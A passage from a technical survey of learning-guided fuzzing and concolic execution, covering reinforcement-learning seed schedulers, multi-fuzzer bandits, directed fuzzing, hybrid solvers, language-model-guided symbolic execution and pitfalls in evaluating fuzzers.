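A bandit does not account for what a seed may lead to later, such as a single new input that lets the fuzzer reach a large part of the program. Cunha, Müller and colleagues tried to train an agent that considers these later effects in *Seed Scheduling in Fuzz Testing as a Markov Decision Process*. They presented the work at a workshop in October 2025 and published it in January 2026.

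The agent receives AFL++'s coverage map (the full table of edge counts) and the time left in the campaign. It picks an edge the fuzzer has already covered, and AFL++ looks up its favored seed for that edge. The agent also sets the seed's energy, from 10% to 300% of AFL++'s usual amount. The agent's reward is the share of the seed's altered copies that reach a new edge or a new range of counts. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps later still counts for about 37% of its value, which gives the agent an incentive to plan.

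The group trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that improves the policy in small steps to keep learning stable. One network chooses actions, and a second estimates the total future reward from the current state.

PPO normally learns from many separate attempts at a task, but a fuzzing campaign is one long attempt. Cunha and colleagues therefore split the seeds into groups, each with its own coverage record, and let the agent rotate among them, treating each group as a shorter campaign.

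They ran it on pdftotext, the PDF tool Böttinger and colleagues had used for mutation learning. After eight hours, AFL++ with its default settings had covered about 4% more edges than the agent. A second version, in which the agent chose only the seed and AFL++ set the energy, did no better. The full agent saved about four times as many test cases as AFL++, but mainly because an input could count as new within one group even if another group had already reached the same code.

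The second network's estimates of future rewards are more informative than the coverage gap. Their explained variance stayed near zero throughout. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 means that the network did no better than guessing the average every time. An agent can hardly plan without a useful estimate of which states are promising.

Cunha and colleagues give four reasons for the failure. The agent could not practice on other programs beforehand, because a given position in the coverage map stands for different code in each program. The campaign was effectively a single episode, in which coverage only grows, so the agent could never go back and try another choice from the same point. Each action took a full round of fuzzing, which limited the data the agent could learn from. Tuning PPO's many settings in such a noisy environment would also have taken far more computing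 power.

The size of the coverage map makes the shortage of data worse. The agent's networks begin with a layer of 64 units connected to every entry in the map. For a program with 10,000 edges, the agent would have eight hours to learn 640,000 weights in that layer alone.

The test covered only one program, with a handful of runs. Grouping the seeds and pausing for communication also changed how AFL++ worked, and the group did not test an agent that made random choices under the same conditions, so it is hard to know how much of the 4% gap came from bad decisions. A longer campaign or a more compact description of the program's state might give a different result. Cunha and colleagues call it debatable whether full planning is worth the complexity here, since the long-term effects of a choice are so hard to predict.

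### Six options instead of thousands

Giving the learner fewer options can make the problem easier. No single fuzzer is best on every program, so some researchers run several that share their seeds and train a scheduler to divide the computing time among them.

*Dynamic Multi-Fuzzer Scheduling via Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 conference poster by Matsubayashi and Sugiyama, describes an agent that chooses between running AFL++ for ten iterations and running Angora, a fuzzer that works on satisfying branch conditions. The agent's input is simple counts, such as how many seeds the fuzzers have found, and its reward is the number of new seeds. After 10,000 training cycles on a program, the agent covered more code in that program than random switching did, though random switching is a fairly weak baseline. An agent trained on the DNS server bind9 gave a clear improvement on only one of four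 other programs, a library that also handles network packets.

*CAROL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the transfer problem by learning from scratch on each program. It is a contextual bandit, which means it uses information about the current situation to make each choice. About every two minutes, it chooses which of six fuzzers, including AFL++ and honggfuzz, to run next. It tracks 15 signals for each fuzzer, such as how long the fuzzer has gone without progress and what kind of code it has been reaching. A small statistical model for each fuzzer predicts the reward from its next turn. CAROL adds random noise to each prediction, with more noise where it has less evidence, and runs the fuzzer with the highest noisy prediction.

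The context matters because a fuzzer's success rate changes during a campaign. Liu and colleagues found that the reward per turn fell over the campaign in 96.7% of 1,841 records of individual fuzzers. The rate drops as a fuzzer uses up the easy discoveries, and may recover when another fuzzer finds a seed that opens up new code. Basic Thompson sampling assumes fixed odds, so old successes can make it overestimate a fuzzer's current odds.

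Liu and colleagues ran each scheduler ten times on nine Magma programs, for 24 hours on six cores. The figures below are the average number of distinct bugs per run, added up over the nine programs.

| Method | Distinct bugs |
|---|---|
| CAROL | 34.2 |
| Best single fuzzer for each program, chosen with hindsight | 32.0 |
| Three earlier schedulers | 28.4 to 29.0 |
| CAROL without the 15 signals | 28.0 |
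| CAROL without the random noise | 25.2 |

These are some of the strongest results for learning in fuzzing, because they count bugs and because all the schedulers used the same fuzzers, reward and computing time. BandFuzz, an earlier scheduler that uses Thompson sampling on each fuzzer's past coverage, scored 28.4. The last two rows suggest that CAROL's advantage comes from the context and also depends heavily on exploration. Without the noise, CAROL settled on one fuzzer and never returned to the others.

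The advantage over the best earlier scheduler was statistically clear on only two of the nine programs, though, and Liu and colleagues did not test simply giving every fuzzer equal time. They also ran CAROL on five other C++ programs and found 120 previously unknown bugs that cause crashes, but they had no comparison fuzzer there and did not assess whether an attacker could exploit the crashes.

### Rewards that arrive sooner

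Faster feedback also helps. CLUTCH, Foley and colleagues' system for fuzzing JavaScript engines, learns from every test. A JavaScript engine is the part of a browser that runs a web page's code. Fuzzers for these engines usually mutate test programs at random places, which often produces code that fails with an error before it reaches anything interesting.

CLUTCH takes a test program, as a list of instructions, and the mutation that the fuzzer will apply, and scores every position where the mutation could be applied. The fuzzer then applies it at the seven highest-scoring positions. The reward is −1 for an invalid result and at least 1 for a valid one, with extra for complex code and for branches that earlier tests seldom reached. Most of this reward is available throughout the campaign, whereas a reward only for reaching new code becomes rarer as the fuzzer makes progress.

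Foley and colleagues added CLUTCH to three JavaScript fuzzers and tested each on the engines used in Chrome, Firefox and Safari, with five 24-hour runs per combination. The share of generated test cases that were valid rose in all nine combinations, by 20.3% on average. With Fuzzilli on Chrome's engine, for example, it rose from 65.9% to 79.3%.

Coverage per test case rose by 8.9% on average, but the change ranged from a 38.6% gain to an 11.9% loss, and three of the nine combinations got worse. CLUTCH also ran fewer tests, partly because its neural network takes time and partly because valid programs run for longer. Total coverage after 24 hours therefore rose by only 2.3% on average, with mixed results. Better choices per test don't guarantee better results per hour, a problem Drozd and Wagner also raised about mutation learning.

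This matters less for processors, which, like operating-system kernels, are slow to test anyway. A processor fuzzer generates short programs, runs them on a simulated processor, and compares the results with those of a reference model. *HiFuzz* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) splits the design of each program between two agents. A Q-network chooses among 1,375 overall layouts, which set things like the program's memory and length. A second agent, trained with PPO, chooses the mix of instructions in each block and how the block ends. An ordinary generator then writes the instructions, so the agents don't have to learn what makes a program valid.

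The coverage reward arrives only after the whole program has run. To give the second agent earlier feedback, Wang and colleagues trained a separate network to score how different each new block is from earlier ones, without running a simulation. They also split the processor into modules and used a bandit-style rule to shift the reward toward the modules with the least coverage.

In 24 hours on Rocket, an open-source processor design, HiFuzz achieved 48.9% more coverage of control-register states than Cascade, the best earlier fuzzer in the comparison. It ran 9,454 tests, about one every nine seconds, while Cascade ran 21,439. HiFuzz spent 30% of its time generating tests, compared with 4% for Cascade, but its tests were good enough to reach higher coverage with fewer than half as many.

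Much of the gain came from the extra rewards. Without the novelty score and the module weighting, the same two agents reached only about 5% more coverage than Cascade. On CVA6, a processor with a different design, full HiFuzz beat Cascade by 7.2% on a broader coverage measure. It also found 30 of 60 planted bugs, while Cascade found 26. Each coverage curve shows a single campaign, so the smaller differences could be partly luck.

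### Aiming at one line of code

Directed fuzzing tests one particular place in a program, for instance to check a recent patch or reproduce a reported bug. The classic tool, AFLGo, favors seeds whose paths come close to the target, measured in jumps between blocks of code. But the shortest route may pass through a check that random mutation will almost never satisfy, while a longer route has only easy checks.

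Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed *DeepGo*, which they first presented at a conference in 2024, to predict which route through a program will reach the target code. The state is the path that a seed takes through the program, compressed to 20 numbers, and the action is the position in the file to mutate. The reward depends on whether the mutated input is closer to the target, whether the unexplored branches along its path look easy to reach, and how fast it runs.

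DeepGo also learns a model of the program's behavior, using six neural networks to predict which path a mutation will produce and what reward it will bring. The agent can then train on simulated mutations, looking several steps ahead, without running the program. This addresses the shortage of data that limited Cunha and colleagues.

The agent learns by soft actor-critic, a method in which one network (the actor) picks actions and others (the critics) estimate their long-term value. "Soft" means the actor is also rewarded for varying its choices, which encourages exploration. About every 20 minutes, the system passes what it has learned to an optimization algorithm, which adjusts five of the fuzzer's settings together: seed choice, energy, number of mutations per input, mutation type and position.

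Lin and colleagues tested DeepGo on 80 target lines in 20 programs, with five 24-hour runs each. The speedups are averages over the targets where a comparison was possible.

| Fuzzer | Targets reached, of 80 | DeepGo's speedup | Known vulnerabilities exposed, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGo | 73 | – | 19 |
| AFLGo | 22 | 3.23× | 14 |
| WindRanger | 19 | 1.81× | 16 |
| BEACON | 11 | 1.72× | 13 |
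| ParmeSan | 9 | 4.83× | 14 |

The predictive model and the pairing of learning agent and optimizer both seem to matter a great deal to DeepGo. It reached 32 targets without the model and 18 without the agent and optimizer, the latter slightly fewer than AFLGo, on which it is built.

The comparison somewhat favors DeepGo. BEACON and ParmeSan failed to build many of the programs, which lowers their counts, and DeepGo had an extra GPU for its networks. Lin and colleagues also left out AFL++, even though they had chosen the targets from lines that it reached between 1 and 48 hours into a run. Their figures imply that AFL++ reached 29 of the 80 targets within 24 hours without using their locations, which is more than AFLGo reached but far fewer than DeepGo's 73. This choice of targets favors AFL++, since every target was a line it had reached.

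### What the successes share

Small action sets are part of the explanation. CAROL has six options and the two-fuzzer agent has two. HiFuzz has many more, but it leaves the individual instructions to a generator, and DeepGo reduces an action to a single number. By contrast, Cunha and colleagues' agent had to choose among every edge the fuzzer had covered.

Quick feedback is common too, but CAROL does well with two-minute turns. How much data the learner gets, relative to how much it has to learn, seems to matter more. Six cores running two-minute turns for 24 hours give CAROL at most about 4,300 results, and its model has only 17 weights for each fuzzer. When Liu and colleagues replaced that model with an even simpler linear one, they detected no difference in the number of bugs found. HiFuzz and DeepGo use much larger networks, but each also gets training signal without running the target.

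Most of the successful systems also do not rely on new coverage alone. CLUTCH rewards valid code, HiFuzz rewards unfamiliar blocks, and DeepGo rewards progress toward a target. CAROL does use new coverage, but it accounts for how each fuzzer's prospects change.

This pattern is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly by varying the number of actions or the delay before feedback while holding everything else fixed. The systems also do different jobs, some of which may be easier to learn. DeepGo shows that planning can help when the fuzzer is trying to reach a specific part of the code, which is a different task from finding as much new code as possible.

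When each trial is very expensive, even a bandit may have too little data to learn from. In *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026), a language model investigates each seed, which takes about 80 minutes and costs about $19, so $1,000 covers roughly 53 seeds. The system chooses seeds by a fixed rule that favors variety. With this rule, 99% of the resulting test scenarios passed the system's check for overlap with earlier work, compared with 90% for random choice and 83% for taking the newest seeds first.

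## Concolic execution and learned path selection

Seed scheduling and directed fuzzing can help a fuzzer reach the right check, but the fuzzer still relies on chance to produce the bytes that pass it. Concolic execution computes those bytes instead. It runs the program on an ordinary input, turns each condition the program tests into a formula, and uses a solver to find an input that would reverse the result of one of those tests. The name combines "concrete", for the real input, and "symbolic", for the formulas.

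The first concolic tools date from 2005. Their main problem has always been computation time, since any sizeable program has far more paths than a solver can work through. The engine therefore needs a rule for choosing which path to try next, and researchers have tried to learn that rule with machine learning too.

### Solving for the next input

Suppose a program reads a 4-byte number called tag and a 1-byte number called n from a file, then does this:

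```
if 3 × tag + 7 ≠ 3,000,000,007: stop
size = 2 × n + 6
if size > 16: copy size bytes into a 16-byte buffer
```

The last line contains a buffer overflow. Random mutation would take about 50 days to find the right tag, as with the earlier four-byte check. Copying the expected value from the comparison into the file doesn't help, because the program does arithmetic on the tag before comparing it.

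A concolic engine gets through in three runs:

| Run | Input | Conditions recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | tag = 0, n = 1 | 3 × tag + 7 ≠ 3,000,000,007 |
| 2 | tag = 1,000,000,000, n = 1 | 3 × tag + 7 = 3,000,000,007 and 2n + 6 ≤ 16 |
| 3 | tag = 1,000,000,000, n = 6 | 3 × tag + 7 = 3,000,000,007 and 2n + 6 > 16 |

The first input is arbitrary, and the program stops at once. The engine negates the condition it recorded and passes the result to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas. The solver returns a tag of one billion. The second run gets past the check and records a new condition on n. The engine keeps the condition on the tag and negates the one on n, and the solver returns n = 6. The third run overflows the buffer.

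Cha, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Dynamic Symbolic Execution by Automatically Learning Search Heuristics*, give the general rule. If a run recorded the conditions φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ in that order, the engine picks one of them, φᵢ, and solves

φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φᵢ₋₁ ∧ ¬φᵢ

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The new input follows the old path up to branch i and then goes the other way. If no such input exists, the engine picks another branch. The rule leaves open which i to pick, and that is the choice the learning methods try to improve.

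Symbolic execution, a closely related method, explores a program without starting from a real input. At each branch that depends on the input, the engine splits its current state in two. It therefore accumulates partly explored paths and must repeatedly choose which one to continue. Research on this choice usually uses KLEE, an open-source engine for C and C++ programs.

### Too many paths, and slow solving

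The toy program has two branches but only three paths, because a wrong tag ends the run. If neither branch ended the run, there would be four. With n independent branches there can be up to 2^n paths, so 20 branches can give about a million. Loops make this worse, because each extra iteration counts as a new path.

*Driller* (Stephens, Grosen et al., 2016) describes a small program that reads 100 characters, counts how many are the letter B, and fails if the count is exactly 25. In symbolic execution, each comparison doubles the number of states, for a total of 2^100, or about 10^30. AFL handles this program much better because it records roughly how often the counting step succeeds, regardless of where the Bs are in the file, and so treats an input with noticeably more Bs as progress.

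Each path also takes a lot of computation. The engine has to interpret the program's instructions instead of running them directly on the processor, and the solver has to solve an NP-complete problem, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Solvers can handle some simple hash functions, but they can't solve a check against a cryptographic hash because nobody knows how to invert those functions.

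*Selective Concolic Testing* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example program with four paths, which checks whether x⁷ ≥ 0 and whether y = 0. KLEE took 219 seconds to cover all four paths, and with a 30-second timeout it covered only one. The difficulty comes from x⁷, but a random x satisfies x⁷ ≥ 0 half the time, so that check doesn't need a solver. The check on y does, because a random y almost never equals zero, but it is trivial to solve. Drawing x at random and solving only for y covered all four paths in one second.

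Zhang and colleagues proved that computing the best such split exactly is intractable. Their tool therefore uses a machine-learning model to predict which constraints will make the solver time out, and leaves those to random testing where it can. On a library of numerical routines, it covered 36.89% more statements than the best earlier method. Such routines favor this approach because they use floating-point arithmetic, which is especially hard for solvers.

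### Calling the solver only when the fuzzer is stuck

Hybrid fuzzing divides the work more crudely, using a fuzzer for most of the exploration and concolic execution where random mutation fails. Driller, which Stephens and colleagues built at the University of California, Santa Barbara, is the best-known example.

Stephens and colleagues describe a program as a set of compartments separated by checks for specific values. AFL explores a compartment quickly because many inputs lead somewhere useful, but entering the next one may require one exact number. Once AFL has tried a number of mutations proportional to the input's length without finding a new jump between blocks of code, Driller treats it as stuck. Driller then gives its concolic execution engine the inputs that were the first to reach something new.

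The concolic engine follows each of these inputs with every byte fixed to its actual value, so only one path is possible and the number of paths can't explode. At each branch, the engine checks whether the other side leads to a jump that AFL has never reached. If so, it briefly frees the bytes, solves for an input that takes the other side, and continues along the original path. The new inputs go into AFL's queue, and fuzzing resumes.

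The test set was 126 programs from the qualifying round of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in automated bug finding run by DARPA, the US defense research agency. With 24 hours per program, AFL alone crashed 68 programs, symbolic execution alone crashed 16, and Driller crashed 77, the same number as the contest's top-scoring team.

One of the nine extra programs models electrical circuits. It expects a 32-bit mode number, either 13,980 or 809,110, and AFL reached 58 blocks of code before getting stuck on this check. Two calls to the solver got AFL into a large compartment, where it found another 271 blocks. A third call supplied the exact codes for certain circuit components, and fuzzing from there crashed the program after about two and a quarter hours in total.

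AFL got stuck on 41 programs, and the solver produced new inputs for only 13 of them. In those 13, however, a few solver inputs led to most of the coverage. AFL's first run found 28% of the jumps that Driller eventually covered, the solver's own inputs added 15%, and further fuzzing from those inputs added 57%.

Driller also had 64 extra processor cores for the solver, shared among all the programs, so it had more computing power than AFL in the comparison. This probably matters little for the programs where AFL had to hit one value in four billion by chance.

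A more recent measurement on real software shows a much smaller benefit. *Vulnerability Hunting Using Concolic-Guided Fuzzing* (2025), a master's thesis by Hoos, introduces CFTracer, which pairs AFL++ with the concolic engine SymQEMU and uses no learning. CFTracer did better than AFL++ alone on 16 of 22 test cases from FuzzBench, a public benchmark for fuzzers, with an average median coverage gain of 1.34%. The gain depended on whether SymQEMU found inputs that AFL++ had not.

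The drop has at least two plausible causes. AFL++ now includes some techniques for getting past exact-value checks that need less computation than a solver, so a solver adds less than it did in 2016. Real programs may also have fewer such checks than DARPA's contest programs. A small gain in coverage can still matter if the new code contains a bug, but the 1.34% gain is a useful comparison when a paper reports severalfold gains from a learned method.

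### Dr.PathFinder

Driller solves for every new jump it finds along a path, and many of the resulting inputs reach no interesting code. Dr.PathFinder, a hybrid fuzzer from 2022, uses deep reinforcement learning to be more selective. When concolic execution reaches a branch, it uses a Q-network to evaluate the current state and select which way to go. It explores deep paths first and prunes shallow ones, which is meant to save memory and slow the growth in the number of states.

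The agent chooses partly at random throughout the campaign because fuzzing keeps producing states that the network has not been trained on.

Q-learning suits this task better than it suited the 2018 PDF experiment, where the fuzzer restored the original file after every step. Here each branch taken determines which branches follow, so a branch that brings no immediate reward may still be the only way to reach a large part of the program.

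The test programs came from CB-multios, a version of DARPA's contest programs that the security company Trail of Bits adapted to run on Linux, Windows and macOS. On the cases with deep bugs, Dr.PathFinder found about five times as many bugs as AFL and about twice as many as Driller with AFL. It also generated 19 times fewer test cases than Driller and used at least 2% less memory.

The drop in test cases is the most informative of these figures because it suggests that the great majority of Driller's inputs on these programs contributed little, and that a learned filter can remove them without losing the deep bugs. The memory saving is small by comparison, even though reducing memory use was one of the aims.

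Dr.PathFinder did poorly on bugs in shallow paths, as one would expect from a system that prunes them. The fivefold gain comes from cases that suit the method, so it may not carry over to a new program, where the tester doesn't know how deep the bugs are. It would be sensible to run an ordinary fuzzer alongside it, since random mutation does well on shallow code.

In *Making Symbolic Execution Promising by Learning Aggressive State-Pruning Strategy*, Cha and Oh (2020) also learn which states to discard, and they report large gains in KLEE's coverage and bug finding on open-source C programs. So pruning can help on more than contest programs, although their system, unlike Dr.PathFinder, doesn't prioritize deeper paths.

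### What purpose-built programs can show

DARPA's programs suit some questions well. Each has a known flaw, so researchers can count the bugs a tool missed as well as those it found, which is impossible with ordinary software. They can also compare tools on the same programs. The programs are fairly demanding, with complex protocols and large input spaces, and Stephens and colleagues stress that they are not toys.

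But their developers wrote them to challenge program-analysis tools, and chose how many exact-value checks to include and what to hide behind them. A good result on such a set is strong evidence that a method can get past a certain kind of obstacle, but weak evidence about how often that obstacle keeps a fuzzer from reaching a bug in, say, a PDF reader. Selecting only the deep-bug cases narrows the evidence further.

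The Driller group found that adding a solver increased the number of contest programs AFL crashed by 13%, while Hoos found that it increased AFL++'s coverage on FuzzBench by 1.34%. The two measures are different, but the results illustrate the gap between contest programs and real software. Dr.PathFinder's multiples might shrink similarly on real software, or they might not, since choosing better paths could matter more in larger programs.

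### River and the cost of each solver call

Researchers at the University of Bucharest instead tried to call the solver less often in River, an open-source testing framework.

The starting point is generational search, a method from Microsoft's in-house tool SAGE. *RiverConc* (Paduraru, Ghimis and Stefanescu, 2020) explains it with a small function that crashes on the input "bad!". Given the input "good", the function tests four bytes and the engine records four conditions. The engine then negates each condition in turn, so one run yields four new inputs: "bood", "gaod", "godd" and "goo!". Each new input carries a marker that stops the engine from negating earlier branches again. The engine runs all four, scores them by how many unseen blocks of code they reach, and expands the best one next. The search finds "bad!" in under a millisecond.

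One run of a real program may pass thousands of branches, and generational search would call the solver for each. River's learned version uses a deep Q-network to estimate the value of flipping each branch, and calls the solver only for the promising ones. The state is the sequence of branches in a run, with each branch's location, its condition and whether the program took it, and an action is a branch to flip. *Optimizing decision making in concolic execution using reinforcement learning* (Paduraru, Stefanescu and Paduraru, 2020) adds an LSTM to the network, the same kind of memory layer that FuzzerGym uses, to pick up patterns in the order of the branches. Users can change the reward to suit what they are testing for.

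The few milliseconds that a network needs are a serious problem for mutation but matter little here, because a solver call may take seconds. It is harder to judge whether the network's estimates are good enough. The University of Bucharest's *River* page offers the learned tool alongside the ordinary one and lists tests on FuzzBench-style benchmarks as future work.

Q-learning can also steer symbolic execution toward one chosen statement. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided Symbolic Execution*, the agent gets a positive reward whenever it reaches a dominator of the target (a statement that every path to the target must pass through) and a negative reward otherwise. In an initial evaluation, this cut the number of explored paths by more than 90% on average. As with DeepGo, a specific target gives the agent regular signs of progress, which it lacks in a general search for new code.

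### Learning from finished runs

Engineers have written many fixed rules for choosing paths, but none works well on every program. Cha and colleagues compared several in concolic testing. A rule that favors branches close to unexplored code was the best on the text editor vim but did badly on the XML parser expat. The best rule on expat, which favors branches in unfamiliar surroundings, did worse than random choice on vim. KLEE's built-in rules were just as inconsistent. The one that prefers paths with few branches ranked first on one small Unix tool and outside the top six on another.

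ParaDySE tunes a path-selection rule to each program. It defines a large family of rules whose behavior depends on adjustable parameters, tries some settings, and uses the results to narrow the search for better ones. On every program tested, the tuned rule reached considerably more branches than existing rules did. The tuning takes many runs of the program, so it is worthwhile mainly for software that a team will test repeatedly.

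Learch (2021) tries to avoid that cost by learning one rule for all programs. Jingxuan He (2022), in *Learning to Explore Paths for Symbolic Execution*, defines the ideal value of a state as

reward = new code covered by all tests that descend from the state ÷ time spent on the state and its descendants

In his example, one state leads to four new blocks of code in 2 units of time, for a reward of 2. An earlier state on the same path leads to the same four blocks, but its descendants also include dead ends and take 10 units in total, so its reward is 0.4.

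The engine can't calculate this reward during a run, because it depends on what happens later. Learch therefore collects finished runs, where every term is known, computes each state's reward, and trains neural networks to predict it from simple features of the state. This is supervised learning, since the training data contain the right answer for each state, and it avoids the trial and error that makes reinforcement learning need so much data. The first training runs use hand-written rules, and later rounds add runs that used the learned rule.

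Jingxuan He and colleagues trained Learch on half of the coreutils, a collection of small Unix tools, where a single run can produce 10,000 to 100,000 states. They then tested it on ten larger programs. Learch found 24 violations of the kind that an undefined-behavior sanitizer reports, the same number as the best hand-written rule and one more than a combination of several rules. Its advantage was clearer when its test cases served as seeds for AFL. AFL found 128 such violations with Learch's test cases, 118 with those from the best hand-written rule and 97 with those from the combination. AFL also discovered more paths when it started from Learch's test cases.

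In a later comparison of 14 search rules on 11 real programs, however, Learch came last. It found 9 distinct violations, while a built-in KLEE rule that picks paths at random found 81 (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery*). The comparison used Learch's original trained networks, which depend on an older version of KLEE, so the old engine may partly explain the result. Even so, having to retrain or rebuild a learned rule every few years removes much of its advantage over a random one.

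Ruaro and Dresel (2021) had more success with transfer. They learned patterns from paths that had led to known vulnerabilities instead of from coverage. They reported that these patterns carried over to unseen programs, and that their method triggered more vulnerabilities than earlier methods, including some that those methods had missed.

### Language models as guides

Coverage rules give all new code equal priority. A language model can analyze the code first and predict where bugs are likely to be. Chen and colleagues built KleeCopilot on this idea.

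Before the search starts, the model reads each function, with its lines numbered, and marks the lines where input data could cause a memory error or undefined behavior. KleeCopilot then calculates the number of steps from each point in the program to the nearest marked line, and KLEE continues the path that is closest to one. If a path is in a loop with no marked lines, the search prioritizes leaving the loop. If the search executes 35 million instructions without reaching new code, it switches to choosing paths at random.

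The model runs only before the search starts, so its slowness doesn't delay the search. Marking 12 programs, with about 750,000 lines of code in total, cost between $1.69 and $24.41 with the three commercial models tested.

Each search rule ran five times on each program, for ten hours per run. The figures are distinct violations over 11 programs.

| Search rule | Distinct violations |
|---|---|
| KleeCopilot | 87 |
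| KLEE's random path choice | 81 |
| Empc | 70 |
| KleeCopilot with random marks | 61 |
| KleeCopilot with no marks | 60 |
| KleeCopilot without the loop rule | 58 |
| Learch | 9 |

*Empc* (Yao and She, 2025) uses no learning. It analyzes the program's structure to find a small set of paths that together cover the code, and Chen and colleagues treat it as the best earlier method. KleeCopilot beat *Empc* by 24% and covered more than twice as many lines, but it found only six more violations than random path choice. Without useful marks, KleeCopilot did much worse than random choice, so the language model mostly made up for a weakness in the rest of the search rule.

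Four of the seven models, from a small DeepSeek coding model to GPT-4o, led to exactly 87 violations each, and the other three led to 60, 60 and 54. Marks from three conventional code scanners led to 60 each. No version had a total between 60 and 87, possibly because a single group of about 27 related violations, perhaps in one program, accounts for the gap. If so, there is much less evidence for the better models' advantage than the totals suggest.

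Most of the 87 are also minor. After reviewing them, Chen and colleagues reported 18 to the programs' developers, who confirmed 12 and fixed 9. The other 69 count as undefined behavior, such as arithmetic that overflows without corrupting memory.

The experiment gives good evidence against using coverage as a stand-in for bugs found. With the language model's guidance switched off and the loop rule left on, KleeCopilot covered slightly more code but found 26 fewer violations.

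A language model can also help during the search. *Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration* (Eslamimehr, 2026) uses GPT-5.1 to rank batches of unexplored branches in Java programs. When the solver fails to solve a formula, the model suggests a simpler one or a new input. The engine runs every suggested input on the real program and records the conditions afresh, so a bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false result. Eslamimehr reports better coverage than ordinary concolic testing, random testing and a genetic algorithm. He tested the method only on a simplified payment system and ten programs he wrote for the purpose, so the results demonstrate the method more than they measure its performance.

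The largest gains so far come from changing the program rather than the order in which the engine explores it. In *Symbolon* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent rewrites the source code to make it easier for KLEE to analyze. In one example, an image library reads a 16-bit number from the file and loops that many times, which could mean tens of thousands of iterations and a new path for each. The 300-byte test file has room for at most 23 entries, so the agent replaces the loop with one of fixed length. It also replaces a multiplication that slows KLEE down with a constant and deletes a line that only prints a message. After an hour, KLEE's test cases covered 1,660 lines of the library, up from 1,251.

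These edits change what the program does, which would normally invalidate the results. Zhu and colleagues therefore use the altered program only to generate test cases, run those test cases on the original, and count only the coverage and errors found there. The system learns its edits on small programs, where they are easy to try out, and stores the useful ones as instructions for the agent.

Across 32 real programs and 16 search rules, Symbolon increased line coverage by a factor of 3.69 on average and cut the solver's time per query by a factor of 123. It helped with every search rule, so a team could combine it with a learned rule. Zhu and colleagues also used it with an existing symbolic-execution tool for the Linux kernel and found 21 previously unknown bugs, which they reported to the maintainers.

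## How learning-guided fuzzers compare with conventional ones

Reported results for the learned methods described so far range from a 4% loss to severalfold gains. This spread comes partly from the methods and partly from how researchers tested them. Chance, the seeds, the length of the run and the target program can each change which of two fuzzers looks better.

### How a test can mislead

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees, Ruef and colleagues examined 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every paper's evaluation. To check whether such problems matter in practice, they used more than 50,000 CPU hours to compare AFL with AFLFast, a variant that schedules its seeds differently.

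Over 30 runs on nm, a small tool for inspecting compiled programs, the median number of crashing inputs found was 400 for AFL and about 1,250 for AFLFast. Comparing a single run of each could have reversed the ranking, because one AFL run found about 1,200 and one AFLFast run found about 800. Nearly three fifths of the 32 papers seemed to compare single runs.

The length of the run also affected the comparison. On an image converter, AFLFast led by nearly 40 crashes to none at the 13-hour mark, but by the end of the 24-hour run its lead had shrunk to 52 against 39. The choice of seed file had an even larger effect. In nm, AFLFast found over 1,000 crashes when it started from an empty file, but with a small real file it found 24 and AFL found 23. AFLFast's advantage also depended on the program and disappeared on the two image programs.

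Counting crashes instead of bugs was probably the worst of these problems. AFL counts a crash as "unique" if its coverage differs in certain ways from that of earlier crashes. To count the bugs behind such crashes in one program, Klees and colleagues applied all of the developers' later patches and grouped the crashes by the patch that stopped them. Nine patches stopped all 57,142 "unique" crashes.

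To compare two fuzzers fairly, researchers give both the same seeds, processor cores and time, usually at least 24 hours, and run them on a varied set of programs. They count real bugs as well as coverage, because coverage correlates with bug finding but doesn't guarantee it. They also repeat every run and apply a statistical test to the results.

Three runs of each fuzzer are too few to show a statistically significant difference at the customary 5% threshold with the Mann-Whitney U test, the usual test for fuzzers. The test uses only the order of the results, and the strongest possible result is that all three runs of one fuzzer beat all three runs of the other. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, and two of them separate the groups completely, so two equally good fuzzers would produce such a result 10% of the time. With five runs each, complete separation happens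 by chance in 2 cases out of 252, or 0.8%. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, recommend at least ten runs, and more if the difference is small.

Testing on many programs increases the risk of finding a difference by chance. If two equally good fuzzers are compared on 20 programs, with a 5% chance of a false positive on each, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 64%, so a single significant win among many programs is weak evidence that one fuzzer is better.

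An evaluation should compare a learned fuzzer with both the best conventional fuzzer available and the tool it extends. Otherwise, as *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) points out, a difference between the programs that is unrelated to learning may explain the result. The most revealing baseline is often the same fuzzer with random choices in place of learned ones.

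Schloegel and colleagues compared DARWIN, a 2023 fuzzer that adjusts the probability of each mutation with an evolutionary algorithm, with a version that changed the probabilities at random at regular intervals. They found no statistically significant difference in coverage. DARWIN still ranked slightly above AFL, so varying the mix of mutations may help a little, but this test gives no evidence that DARWIN learned a better mix.

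### Paying for the learner

Suppose a fuzzer executes 1,000 runs a second and a learned component cuts this to 800. To break even, each run must be 1,000 ÷ 800 = 1.25 times as productive, so the learner has to find 25% more per run. In general, if the learner costs a fraction c of the speed, the gain it needs is

required gain per run = c ÷ (1 − c)

A fuzzer that runs 5% fewer tests per second must gain 5.3% more coverage per test to break even. A 50% slowdown requires a 100% gain, and a 90% slowdown requires 900%. The JavaScript system CLUTCH gained an average of 8.9% in coverage per test, which would offset a slowdown of only about 8%.

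Comparisons should also count training time. FuzzerGym's network took eight hours to train, so a team that trained it for a single 24-hour campaign should compare the result with about 32 hours of ordinary libFuzzer. Drozd and Wagner used the same network for 125 campaigns, which works out to about four minutes of training per campaign. A learner that works on new programs without retraining therefore takes much less time overall than one that must be retrained for each program.

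Hardware is harder to compare. If a learning-guided fuzzer uses one processor core and a graphics card that costs as much to rent as ten cores, a fair comparison would run AFL++ on eleven cores. Few studies do this, and it would probably turn some reported gains into losses.

### FuzzBench and Magma

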